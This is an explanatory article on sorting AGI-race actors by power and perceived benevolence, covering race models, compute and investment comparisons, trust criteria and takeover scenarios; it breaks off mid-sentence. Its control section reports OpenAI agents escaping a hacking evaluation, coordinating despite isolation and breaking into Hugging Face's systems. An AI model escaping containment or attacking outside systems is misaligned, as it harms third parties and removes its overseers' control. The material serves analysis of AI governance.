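# Classifying actors in the race to AGI by power and perceived benevolence

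## What it means to classify actors by power and benevolence

Classifying actors by power and benevolence means sorting the states and companies competing to lead in advanced AI by two judgements: how much each could control, and whether it would use that control well. Arguments about who should lead usually rest on these judgements. People make them in policy papers, game-theoretic models and ordinary political argument, often without spelling them out.

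Suppose two developers are equally close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. They have similar chips, staff and money, but an observer trusts the first and distrusts the second. The usual advice is to help the first, or at least stop competing with it, so that it has time to slow down and test. The usual advice for dealing with the second is to deny it chips, outrun it, or refuse to cooperate until it accepts inspection. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included the first kind of advice in its 2018 charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, but made no such promise about projects without those qualities. Since the two developers have the same power, the advice differs only because of the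 observer's judgement of their character.

### Why the winner's character seems to matter

An actor in these schemes is any state, company, faction or person whose choices someone is classifying. An AI race is a contest in which actors hurry to reach AGI, or superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), because each expects to gain by arriving first or to suffer if a rival does. Fear of a rival can be enough to make an actor race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and putting safety first, and varies the capability gap between them and how bad they consider a catastrophe. When the states have nearly equal capabilities, fear of the other's first-mover advantage can outweigh fear of catastrophe. Both then race, even if they accept that doing so will probably end in catastrophe.

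People disagree about what reaching AGI first would bring. The largest prize under discussion is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research group's work-in-progress note, describes how an AGI project might gain one. If the builders can align an AGI (get it to pursue the aims they give it), someone has to choose those aims. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including the power to change the rules later. If the AGI then does AI research so well that progress feeds on itself (an "intelligence explosion") and the project quickly reaches superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army at great speed, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. It could still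 choose to hand power back, for instance by publishing the model, but that decision would be its own.

The winner's character seems to matter so much because its own restraint would be nearly the only limit on its actions. Other countries can bargain with an ordinary great power, retaliate against it, or wait for its next government. They could do very little of that with an actor that held a decisive strategic advantage.

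Forethought presents the scenario as speculative and dependent on how fast, sustained and concentrated the intelligence explosion turns out to be, all of which are unknown. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Capabilities may rise so smoothly that being one step ahead is never enough to dominate a rival. Under current cybersecurity, states can steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a rival could catch up if it has the skill to use and improve the stolen model. And a state that expects to be dominated has a motive to sabotage or bomb the leader's project before it is finished.

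These objections make it less likely that one actor's character alone determines the outcome, but character still matters. The prospect of sabotage makes it matter in a different way, because rivals would strike based on what they believe about the leader. Anyone who puts great weight on benevolence is therefore also predicting how large the winner's lead will be.

Power here means what an actor can actually direct, rather than what it formally owns or commands. A company may own the best model in the world and still control much less than that suggests. Forethought rates a private company as the least likely kind of project to become a de facto world government, because the government of its home country starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force.

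### What "benevolence" runs together

Strictly speaking, benevolence concerns intentions. It means being willing to use power for the good of others as well as oneself. In arguments about AI, people tend to use the word to cover caution and legitimacy too, along with their own impressions of all three. Their advice goes wrong when an actor has some of these qualities but not others, or when their impressions are mistaken.

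Caution is the willingness and ability to give up speed for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) distinguishes it from intent, arguing that catastrophe could follow if a malevolent actor gained a decisive advantage or if an actor failed to align its superintelligence, perhaps through lack of caution. A benevolent actor could also cause the second kind of catastrophe. Even leaders who want to be cautious may be unable to slow down. They might want to spend a year on testing but have a rival three months behind them and investors who will not wait. A malevolent actor may be extremely careful, since a dictator also wants machines that obey. OpenAI's charter required the project it would help to be both value-aligned and safety-conscious.

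Power is legitimate when an actor gains and uses it by accepted procedures and answers for it to the people it affects. A founder with excellent aims who came to rule the world by releasing software would have very little legitimacy. Forethought objects to private AGI projects on these grounds, arguing that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for holding political power, and that the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society, would have ultimate control. This objection would hold even if every shareholder were benevolent. Conversely, an elected government can follow accepted procedures while pursuing selfish aims abroad, and the foreigners it harms have no vote.

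Perceived benevolence is benevolence as a particular observer judges it. The observer may be mistaken, and two observers may disagree about the same actor, so calling a developer "trusted" is incomplete without saying who trusts it. Perception matters because actors respond to what they believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes one situation in which two states would both rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race on to a risky victory while it pauses. The outcome then depends on diplomatic trust and the signalling of intentions, because the states can end up racing if neither believes that the other sincerely wants to pause.

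Some race models use a narrower quantity called enmity, which is how bad one competitor thinks it would be for another to win safely, with an AI that works as its builders intended. Enmity excludes the risk of accidents, so a competitor might feel none towards a careless friend and still have good reason to want that friend to lose.

### Where the two factors come from

People have long sorted rulers by power and purpose. In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle classified constitutions by how many people hold supreme power and whose benefit they use it for.

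| Who rules | For the common interest | For the rulers' own interest |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Constitutional government | Democracy |

The left-hand column shows how many people share supreme authority, not how much power they have, since every constitution in the table has a supreme authority. Aristotle had doubts about counting. He argued that wealth and poverty are the real difference between oligarchy and democracy, and that the numbers follow only because the rich are few everywhere and the poor are many. Modern measures of power also risk substituting something easy to count for the factor that makes the difference.

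He also saw that finding good rulers does not settle whether their rule is legitimate, because if the good always hold office, everyone else is excluded. He remarked that people who argue over who deserves power are judging themselves, which most of them do badly. A developer that vouches for its own good character is in the same position.

Aristotle's second axis concerns what rulers actually aim at, whereas J. David Singer's 1958 article on Cold War disarmament dealt only in estimates. His formula, as Greenhough quotes it in *The origin of threat assessment*, sets perceived threat equal to estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so the perceived threat is zero if either estimate is zero. Defence analysts still use this rule. Singer wanted to reduce the threat by removing capability, and proposed that states transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. In Greenhough's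 account, the threat instead ended through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell, without anyone first removing the capability.

Both of Singer's terms are the observer's estimates. A peaceful but secretive state can therefore score as a serious threat, and the score may accurately reflect its neighbours' fear while being quite wrong about the threat the state poses.

Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, brought perceived intentions into the theory of alliances. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally against the strongest state, while the rival "bandwagoning" hypothesis predicts that they will join it. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, objected that both usually look at capabilities alone. His balance-of-threat theory holds that states ally against the most threatening state, and that threat depends on power, geographic proximity,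 offensive capability and perceived intentions. He examined the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and concluded that his theory explained their choices better than the other two.

The wider Cold War also fits Walt's theory. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and America had far superior naval and air power. Yet the American side ended up with more than three times the economic output of the Soviet side. If states simply balanced against strength, the coalition should have formed around Moscow. Walt also described a case very close to that of the two developers: when two states are equally powerful but one seems more aggressive, that state is more threatening and more likely to make others align against it. He conceded that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but thought a balance of power would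 be too.

Walt expected misperceptions to correct themselves in time. He noted that the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once events had made Hitler's aims clear. This offers little reassurance in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, where an actor's aims might become clear only after it has won.

He also advised weaker states against relying on a strong friend's good character. A blogger's reading notes, *Walt* (2008), quote his 1985 article as saying that to ally with the dominant power is to trust in its "continued benevolence", and that the safer strategy is to join states that cannot readily dominate their allies. The dominant power's benevolence may not last, because leaders die and governments change, but it will still be able to crush an ally. On this reasoning, a high mark for benevolence should reassure people less as the actor's power grows, since they lose more if the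 mark later turns out to be wrong.

*Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015) found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances, but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. If the pattern carries over to AI, a great power that distrusts the leading developer will probably build up its own programme before it joins anyone else's. Judging a rival malevolent would then tend to produce more racing, whether or not the judgement was sound.

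### No standard scheme, but a common order of work

Some authors place each actor by one measure of power and one measure of benevolence or legitimacy, in what can be called a two-factor scheme. Others offer a typology, which sorts actors into named kinds and may or may not score them on axes. The AI field has no standard scheme of either type, with no agreed pair of axes or common scale, and the approach has no settled name or founder.

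Inoue's workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (February 2026) shows how much a classification depends on its author's choices. Inoue applies Aristotle's table to three futures. In rule by one, a single superintelligence, or the organisation that holds it, monopolises overwhelming intelligence. In rule by a few, several states or corporations compete, and in rule by many, AI systems, people and institutions form an interdependent network. Rule by one takes its good form, the "philosopher king", if alignment succeeds, and its bad form, tyranny, if alignment fails. Inoue considered and rejected other frameworks, including Max Weber's types of legitimacy, which would have assigned "rational legitimacy" to all three futures and so distinguished poorly between them.

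Not all the labels come from Aristotle; the philosopher king is Plato's. The ruler being classified may be a machine, whereas most writing on the AGI race classifies the people and institutions that build one. The two axes, the number of rulers and their purpose, are not independent. Inoue expects competition to push rival powers towards serving themselves, and calls a benevolent group of them highly improbable. The number of rulers is therefore a good predictor of their purpose, and treating the two columns as separate evidence would count some of it twice.

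Different as the schemes are, making one involves the same steps, and anyone checking a finished classification can go through them in order:

1. Choose the actors. "China" or "OpenAI" may be too coarse a unit if factions inside it want different things.
2. Measure each actor's power, as actual control.
3. Judge its intentions, its caution and its legitimacy separately, and record who is judging and on what evidence.
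4. Combine the judgements into categories, which means deciding whether a good mark on one can make up for a bad mark on another.
5. Draw strategic conclusions about whom to help, whom to slow down and whom to bargain with.

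## Choosing the actors and measuring their power

Comparing the United States with China, or either of them with OpenAI, involves a choice of actors that affects the result. The resources counted for a country may include those of companies that compete with one another and refuse government requests, and a company's may include chips that its government could seize.

### Which actors to count

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) divide the possible builders of AGI into state, corporate and rogue actors, and expect a different danger from each.

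They expect states to use AGI for themselves and their allies. In their example, one state suddenly acquires an "oracle", an AGI that can only answer questions. The state's use of the oracle would probably benefit humanity if it has more to gain from better global coordination, but the oracle could give it an incalculable advantage if it wants outsized influence instead. Given the nationalism they saw in current politics, they think it imprudent to count on the state using the oracle in a way that benefits humanity.

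Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy see carelessness as the danger from companies, because the rewards for building AGI first tempt some of them to compromise on safety. Rogue actors are individuals or groups with no national or corporate agenda. Nobody oversees their work, and they might ignore safety or intend harm. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy compare them to the makers of WannaCry, who seemed poorly organised but whose ransomware caused chaos worldwide.

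Dividing the actors this way already judges their character. It links states with domination and companies with corner-cutting, although a company can also seek domination and a government agency can also cut corners. The paper's own example of an institution that misjudged a risk is NASA, a state agency. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA therefore had no single view of the risk, and anyone who asked only the managers would have got the wrong answer.

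The rogue category is also dated. The 2018 paper warned against assuming that a lack of resources would stop a small group from building AGI. The largest American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which no such group could match. A small group is more likely to matter by stealing a model or downloading one with published weights.

The line between states and companies is also blurred. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, contrasts commercial "low-AGI", which is accountable to customers and regulators, with state-grade "high-AGI", which is accountable to a national command, but accepts that the boundary is contested. Commercial advances reach state programmes through staff changing jobs, reverse engineering and espionage, and governments can turn a commercial product into a security matter by imposing export controls. A laboratory can therefore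 move from one category towards the other without changing its model.

Formal authority may also be a misleading guide to power. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. An observer who treated the board as the actor because it controlled Altman on paper would have predicted the wrong outcome.

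A sensible choice of actor is the smallest unit that can make the relevant decision and enforce it. That is usually a government for chip exports, but it may be a company, or one person in it, for the release of a model. In practice, most writers start with two states and a few firms. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world bipolar and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the contest, likewise describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI.

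### What the measures of power capture

Six kinds of evidence recur in these comparisons: computing capacity ("compute"), model capability, talent, money, the ability to deploy AI widely, and coercive or legal power over others.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides the fullest estimate of compute, based largely on customs records. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this method is feasible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *Chart of the Week*, Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, gives the same estimate year by year. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on a market-news site, collects figures from Stanford University, Goldman Sachs and others. These three publications are secondary accounts, good enough for judging the rough size of a gap but not for fine distinctions.

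| Measure and date | United States | China | What it leaves out | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new AI compute, 2022 to June 2026 | about 72% | under 10% | Chips rented abroad; efficiency of software | Banyan Hill |
| Share of GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Everything installed since | Segal |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Quality and use of each model | Segal |
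| Best score on Arena, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | Skills that users do not judge in a chat | Heffernan |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Chinese government funds | Heffernan |
| Projected capital spending by the largest technology firms, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | What the money buys in each country | Heffernan |

America's share of new computing capacity rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill. China received 18% of the chips, but they were weaker, so its share of computing power was only about half as large. The drop from 15% to under 10% between the table's two estimates for China does not show a decline, because one counts new chips and the other counts working clusters.

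Such figures go out of date quickly. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an Epoch AI analysis, Emberson estimates that capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, capacity is about six times as large eighteen months after an estimate, and most of it comes from hardware newer than the estimate.

Raw compute also doesn't measure how well chips run finished models, a task called inference. This matters for power because an actor with many AI workers needs chips to run them on. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that raw compute grew only 2.6 times over the same period, the year to mid-2026. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch AI estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent is working with a very long text already in memory, so the result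 depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. On this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight of its older H200s. A share of raw compute therefore probably understates the advantage of whoever holds the newest chips, which American export controls are meant to keep from China. The estimate is theoretical, however, and when Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

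Better software can partly make up for a shortage of chips. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Chan described Chinese designs that reduce the computation and memory a model needs, for instance by activating only some of its parameters for each word or word fragment. Chinese companies may also use chips that counts of China's chips leave out. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

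Estimates of model capability vary more. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The American lead there is 39 points, which on a scale of this type means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Heffernan gives the lead as 2.7%, but a percentage of an Arena score means little because the scale has no natural zero. The lead is small on everyday requests but can be larger on more specialised work. A joint US–UK assessment found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest American models in cyber capabilities.

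Lead time, meaning how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level, is more useful for thinking about a race. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article of April 2026, puts the American lead at two to three months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work Heffernan summarises, puts it at about 6.5 months. It calculates that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by preventing rivals from distilling their models.

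A country's share of AI talent depends on whether one counts where researchers trained or where they work. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. If fewer of its graduates emigrated, China would also lead in the number of researchers working there.

Measuring power by money gives different results depending on which spending is counted. The United States leads China 23 to 1 in private investment, but about 7.5 to 1 in capital spending by large technology firms. Revenue is the most visible figure for individual companies, but it leaves out their costs and how much of their computing they rent from firms that could withdraw it.

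China looks much stronger in deployment. In a 2026 report, JPMorganChase's research centre describes America as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on spreading cheaper, "good enough" ones through its economy and abroad. The Cipher Brief reports that China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. It also cites more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads show influence but give Alibaba little control, because it cannot take back a model that someone is already running on their own machines. A company that sells access over the internet has fewer ways to spread its model but can cut a customer off.

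That ability is a form of coercive power. Segal warns that technology companies could deny weaker states data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Governments can coerce through courts, police and armies, and a few have nuclear weapons. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a commentary arguing that nuclear deterrence remains the most important element of the AGI race. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike, whoever is ahead. A scheme that counts only chips and models would leave out nuclear deterrence.

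### How AGI could become influence

A state gains little from a capable model until someone uses it to produce goods, win wars or make other countries dependent. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how AI capability becomes power. It covers how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops, so it treats having AGI and having power as separate matters.

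The economic part of the conversion has the most explicit model. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates a leading economy and a follower. He tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy it and how much hardware they have. The gaps feed one another in a loop:

1. Better technology makes it worthwhile to deploy AI more widely.
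2. Wider deployment produces experience and data, which improve the technology.
3. Deployment also raises income, which pays for more hardware.
4. More hardware allows still wider deployment.

The loop is counteracted by the follower's ability to copy the technology and by the time the leader needs to turn money into data centres. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, Sytsma finds two broad outcomes. The two economies converge if copying and delay are strong enough, but even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance if the feedback passes certain thresholds.

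In this model, an intelligence explosion is enough to produce dominance, but dominance can also come from deployment and reinvestment alone. The follower can delay or avoid dominance built through investment, especially if it acts while the gap is small, but it can do little about an intelligence explosion once one is under way. An observer should therefore watch how much deployment improves the leader's models and how quickly the leader turns earnings into new hardware, as well as how capable its best model is.

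*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that a leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. The essay deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, though LawAI's argument about deterrence suggests they would.

Segal argues that if Washington overreaches or politicises its relations with AI companies, foreign partners may come to distrust American technology and adopt less of it. The United States would then have less influence over those partners, even with the best models. The Cipher Brief adds that American strategy overlooks the disruption AGI could cause to workers. A government coping with sudden mass unemployment would have less attention and money for foreign policy.

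Sytsma's model leaves out most of these political effects. It also assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour, that companies can deploy it reliably, and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. His results therefore describe what a lead would be worth to an actor that controls its systems.

### When an actor outgrows its rivals

Rivals can also resist together. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the rise of an AI hegemon as a race between one actor's growth and everyone else's ability to combine against it. A hegemon is an entity that uses superintelligence to gain so much economic or political power that no rival or coalition can effectively constrain it. In the post, "escape velocity" is the threshold beyond which an actor's power sustains itself.

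The threatened actors have to do three things before the leader crosses that threshold: recognise the danger, agree to act together, and bring their power to bear. The condition for hegemony can be written as

*T*(escape) < *T*(recognise) + *T*(coordinate) + *T*(deploy),

where each *T* is a length of time. Suppose the potential coalition has eight times the leader's power and stays the same size, while the leader's power doubles every six months. The leader draws level after eighteen months. A coalition that needs two years to form is too late, although it started with an enormous advantage. If the leader's power doubles only once a year, it needs three years to draw level, and the same coalition forms with a year to spare.

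The post's historical evidence is a set of failed attempts at conquest. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate. When their expansion slowed, unlikely coalitions had time to form, including the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. On this view, a fast transition to superintelligence would favour American hegemony, while one lasting decades would give China and other countries time to form a coalition.

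The post then applies the model to Anthropic, whose rapid growth past $10 billion in revenue surprised many people. It interprets three developments as early attempts to restrain Anthropic: a price war started by Meta, a largely symbolic coalition of AI companies in favour of open-weight models, and Anthropic's disputes with the US government. It concludes that the potential coalition is still stronger than Anthropic but may not stay stronger for long enough to act. This reading of the evidence is generous, since Meta would have ordinary commercial reasons to cut prices even if nobody feared a hegemon.

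The post suggests tracking the race by the growth of companies' annual recurring revenue and countries' shares of AI compute. Both are easy to follow, and America's rising compute share points towards concentration. But revenue doesn't give a company an army, and a country's share combines the chips of competing companies. One commenter objected that the argument switches from companies to countries without explaining why a country would end up controlling the superintelligence. If the transition is fast, the commenter would expect either the developer or no human at all to control the superintelligence.

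Another comment gives a reason why companies might grow larger than history suggests. Big organisations have usually become unwieldy because their members do not fully share information or aims. Copies of one AI might coordinate far better than people, or than AIs from different companies. If so, a single developer would gain more from each additional AI worker than a coalition of developers would. This assumes the copies coordinate on the developer's behalf.

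### Who actually controls the power

Two tests help to establish actual control. Can the government direct the company? And can the company direct its own systems?

The American government's power over AI companies is mostly indirect. Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026, republished by Kritik Bakış) points out that the government does not own the leading laboratories or decide what they build, and cannot direct investment as China's government can. It influences them through policies such as export controls, which amount to an implicit subsidy for American firms. Public money gives it little leverage. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024.

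Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons tested this power. According to Segal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other companies. At the same time, Anthropic's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. The LessWrong post treats Anthropic's resilience in such disputes as a sign of how indispensable its technology has become.

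The episode shows that a government may be able to punish a company without being able to force it to comply. Treating "the United States" as a single actor can also be too coarse, since the state was penalising a supplier that its own forces relied on. Washington might be less constrained in an emergency, and Forethought's point that a home government could monitor a company and take it over by force still holds. Anyone classifying actors should therefore state whether a score for government control describes ordinary politics or a crisis.

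Companies also influence governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers. If a company helps to write the policy that governs it, its compliance is weak evidence that the government has power over it.

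China's government appears to pass the test more easily. Segal thinks the Communist Party is clearly in command, setting long-term strategy and steering private companies towards it, although their interests do not always match the state's. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) describes a "new national system" that mobilises state institutions, elite laboratories and firms together. The Cipher Brief argues against treating this system as a monolith, describing fiercely competitive companies with different business models. Both accounts can be true, because the Party could have the power to overrule any company and still leave most decisions to the market. In that case, China's total compute overstates how much Beijing is directing at any given moment.

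The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is relevant to whether companies control their own AI systems. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities when the agents escaped the evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them.

Investigators later reported that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated and attacked together. A test of hacking skill is an unusual setting, and the incident does not show that the agents were seeking power. But although OpenAI owned the models and had arranged the test, it had too little control to prevent the attack or notice it promptly.

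This qualifies the argument that copies of one AI would strengthen their developer by coordinating well. The agents coordinated, but for a purpose OpenAI had not chosen. If a company cannot reliably direct its agents, adding more may increase the harm it can cause faster than it increases its power.

### Usual errors

An argument that a lead on benchmarks will bring military or economic domination needs to account for factories, energy, soldiers and allies, but people often treat the lead itself as power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned of the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last, and a claim about who is "ahead" is hard to use without those answers.

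Treating a present lead as permanent is just as common, as when someone gives a lead in months and then reasons as if the follower would never catch up. OpenAI researchers writing on international security separate two factors that this reasoning conflates: access to scarce resources determines whether an actor can keep up, while the spread of knowledge affects how fast an advantage erodes. The opposite mistake is to assume that every lead must fade because earlier technologies spread. Sytsma's simulations produce both lasting and fading leads, so either prediction needs evidence about the feedback between deployment, income and hardware.

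Double counting is hard to spot because the measures of power affect one another. Companies use money to buy chips, chips to train models, and good models to attract investment and staff. Someone who gives the United States separate high marks for investment, compute and capability may be counting one advantage three times. Similarly, the Institute for Progress's estimate of lead time is calculated partly from compute. Adding overlapping measures makes the score look better supported than it is. One sign of double counting is a table in which every row depends on the same few companies' spending.

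Adding up a country's resources as if one person commanded them similarly overstates its power. Writers do this when they say "America" decides to slow down or "China" decides to race without specifying which official would give the order or which companies would obey.

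## Judging the intentions and trustworthiness of AI developers

Once an observer knows who really directs a company's chips and models, they still have to judge what those people would do with them. Outsiders cannot observe intentions directly, so they use criteria tied to visible facts. Several sets of criteria exist for AI developers, but much of what they measure is competence or power rather than goodwill.

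### What makes a developer trustworthy

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, published in 1995, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They gave three reasons for finding someone trustworthy:

- Ability means having the skills that the task requires.
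- Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who is trusting, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity means keeping to principles that the person who is trusting finds acceptable.

Ability varies by field. A company can be excellent at training models and poor at containing them, as OpenAI was when its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That failure lowers OpenAI's ability rating but is little evidence about its benevolence. Supporting outside safety researchers is a modest sign of benevolence because rivals can use the results too, but it also brings a company good publicity and recruits.

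Anthropic's military work shows why the definition of integrity includes the observer's own principles. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that, in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic gave up a contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. Journalists later pressed its chief executive, Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Someone who thinks those red lines are too weak can agree that Anthropic respected them and still rate its integrity low.

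### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is a stricter checklist made for AGI developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it almost unedited in 2022. The checklist grades projects on each dimension as "token", "improving" or "adequate", and on some dimensions also "excellent", but Yudkowsky mostly cares whether a project is adequate.

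| Dimension | What earns "token" | What earns "adequate" | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Opponents of aligning AI do not hold power | The whole board understands the danger and would let technical leaders erase the AI to stop its release | Goodwill and competence |
| Research closure | Staff may keep some ideas secret | Everyone accepts secrecy, and only people who need information get it | Competence |
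| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort | Competence |
| Common good commitment | Leaders do not openly favour dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders commit to humanity's considered wishes and show humility in their policies | Goodwill |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI will not automatically obey | A technical lead can invent new safety measures and has almost unlimited authority | Competence and caution |
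| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Power |

Common good commitment is the only criterion that is mainly about goodwill. Trustworthy command also depends on what the leaders believe. Yudkowsky gives the example of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. He agreed with Page that it would be wrong to mistreat a sentient being because it is made of silicon. But he thought that Page expected AGI to turn out friendly by itself and might therefore object to attempts to align it. On this view, Page's mistaken belief would make him dangerous in command even if his values were good.

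Public facts are better evidence for some of these marks than for others. On command, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, bears on common good commitment. Any company that publishes its model weights, as Alibaba does with many Qwen models, fails on closure. It may publish them out of generosity, so a low mark for closure is not evidence of bad intentions.

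Outsiders know little about developers' operational security because companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights. Even the American lead over China is only months, so no developer has the two-year resource lead that Yudkowsky wanted.

In 2017 Yudkowsky thought no AGI project was close to adequate. He rated DeepMind highest on resources and placed OpenAI further behind on several of his six dimensions of adequacy. Rob Bensinger, the colleague who published Yudkowsky's document, still knew of no project in 2022 that came near adequacy on all six. Yudkowsky also expected a merger to make the better project worse. For example, if a project with adequate secrecy merges with one whose secrecy is weaker, the combined project will have the weaker secrecy.

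His standards depend on his forecast that the leading project would spend at least a year with an AGI it could not yet use safely, while anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. Extreme secrecy makes sense then. If the danger builds up more gradually, secrecy is less useful, and it also keeps out people who might notice that a project is going wrong.

The mark for alignment mindset has a different problem. Yudkowsky argued that people who lack this mindset cannot recognise it in others, and concluded that a new project would in practice have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, or possibly the researcher Paul Christiano. He may have been right about how few people understood the alignment problem, but an observer who does not already trust his judgement has no independent way to award the mark.

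### Signs of malevolence and illegitimacy

Some writers in the effective altruism movement start with the worst actors instead. They propose rating how dangerous an actor is by its preferences, its willingness to act on them, and its resources.

An actor's most extreme possible preferences include human extinction and the permanent rule of one ideology. Wanting to win a war is somewhat less extreme. Wanting to win elections or raise profits is much more ordinary, but can still contribute to a catastrophe if an actor pursues it by extreme means. Willingness to act distinguishes a violent cult from people who hold similar views and do nothing about them. An actor's resources can change overnight, for instance if a small group steals a model.

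An AI company normally has ordinary preferences and enormous resources, so its willingness to cause harm in pursuing its aims needs the closest attention. Its record is better evidence of that willingness than its leaders' opinions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. The finding bears on how much harm Meta tolerated while pursuing commercial aims, and does not suggest that anyone there wanted to hurt children. Anyone who scores power separately should leave resources out of the character judgement, or a large company will look worse simply for being large.

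Benevolent people can also be dangerous under this scheme. An employee who fears that a company is becoming too powerful might leak its model to the public and so give a malevolent group access to it.

Anthropic has published tests of legitimacy in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how it wants its model to think and behave. They concern how someone gains or uses power:

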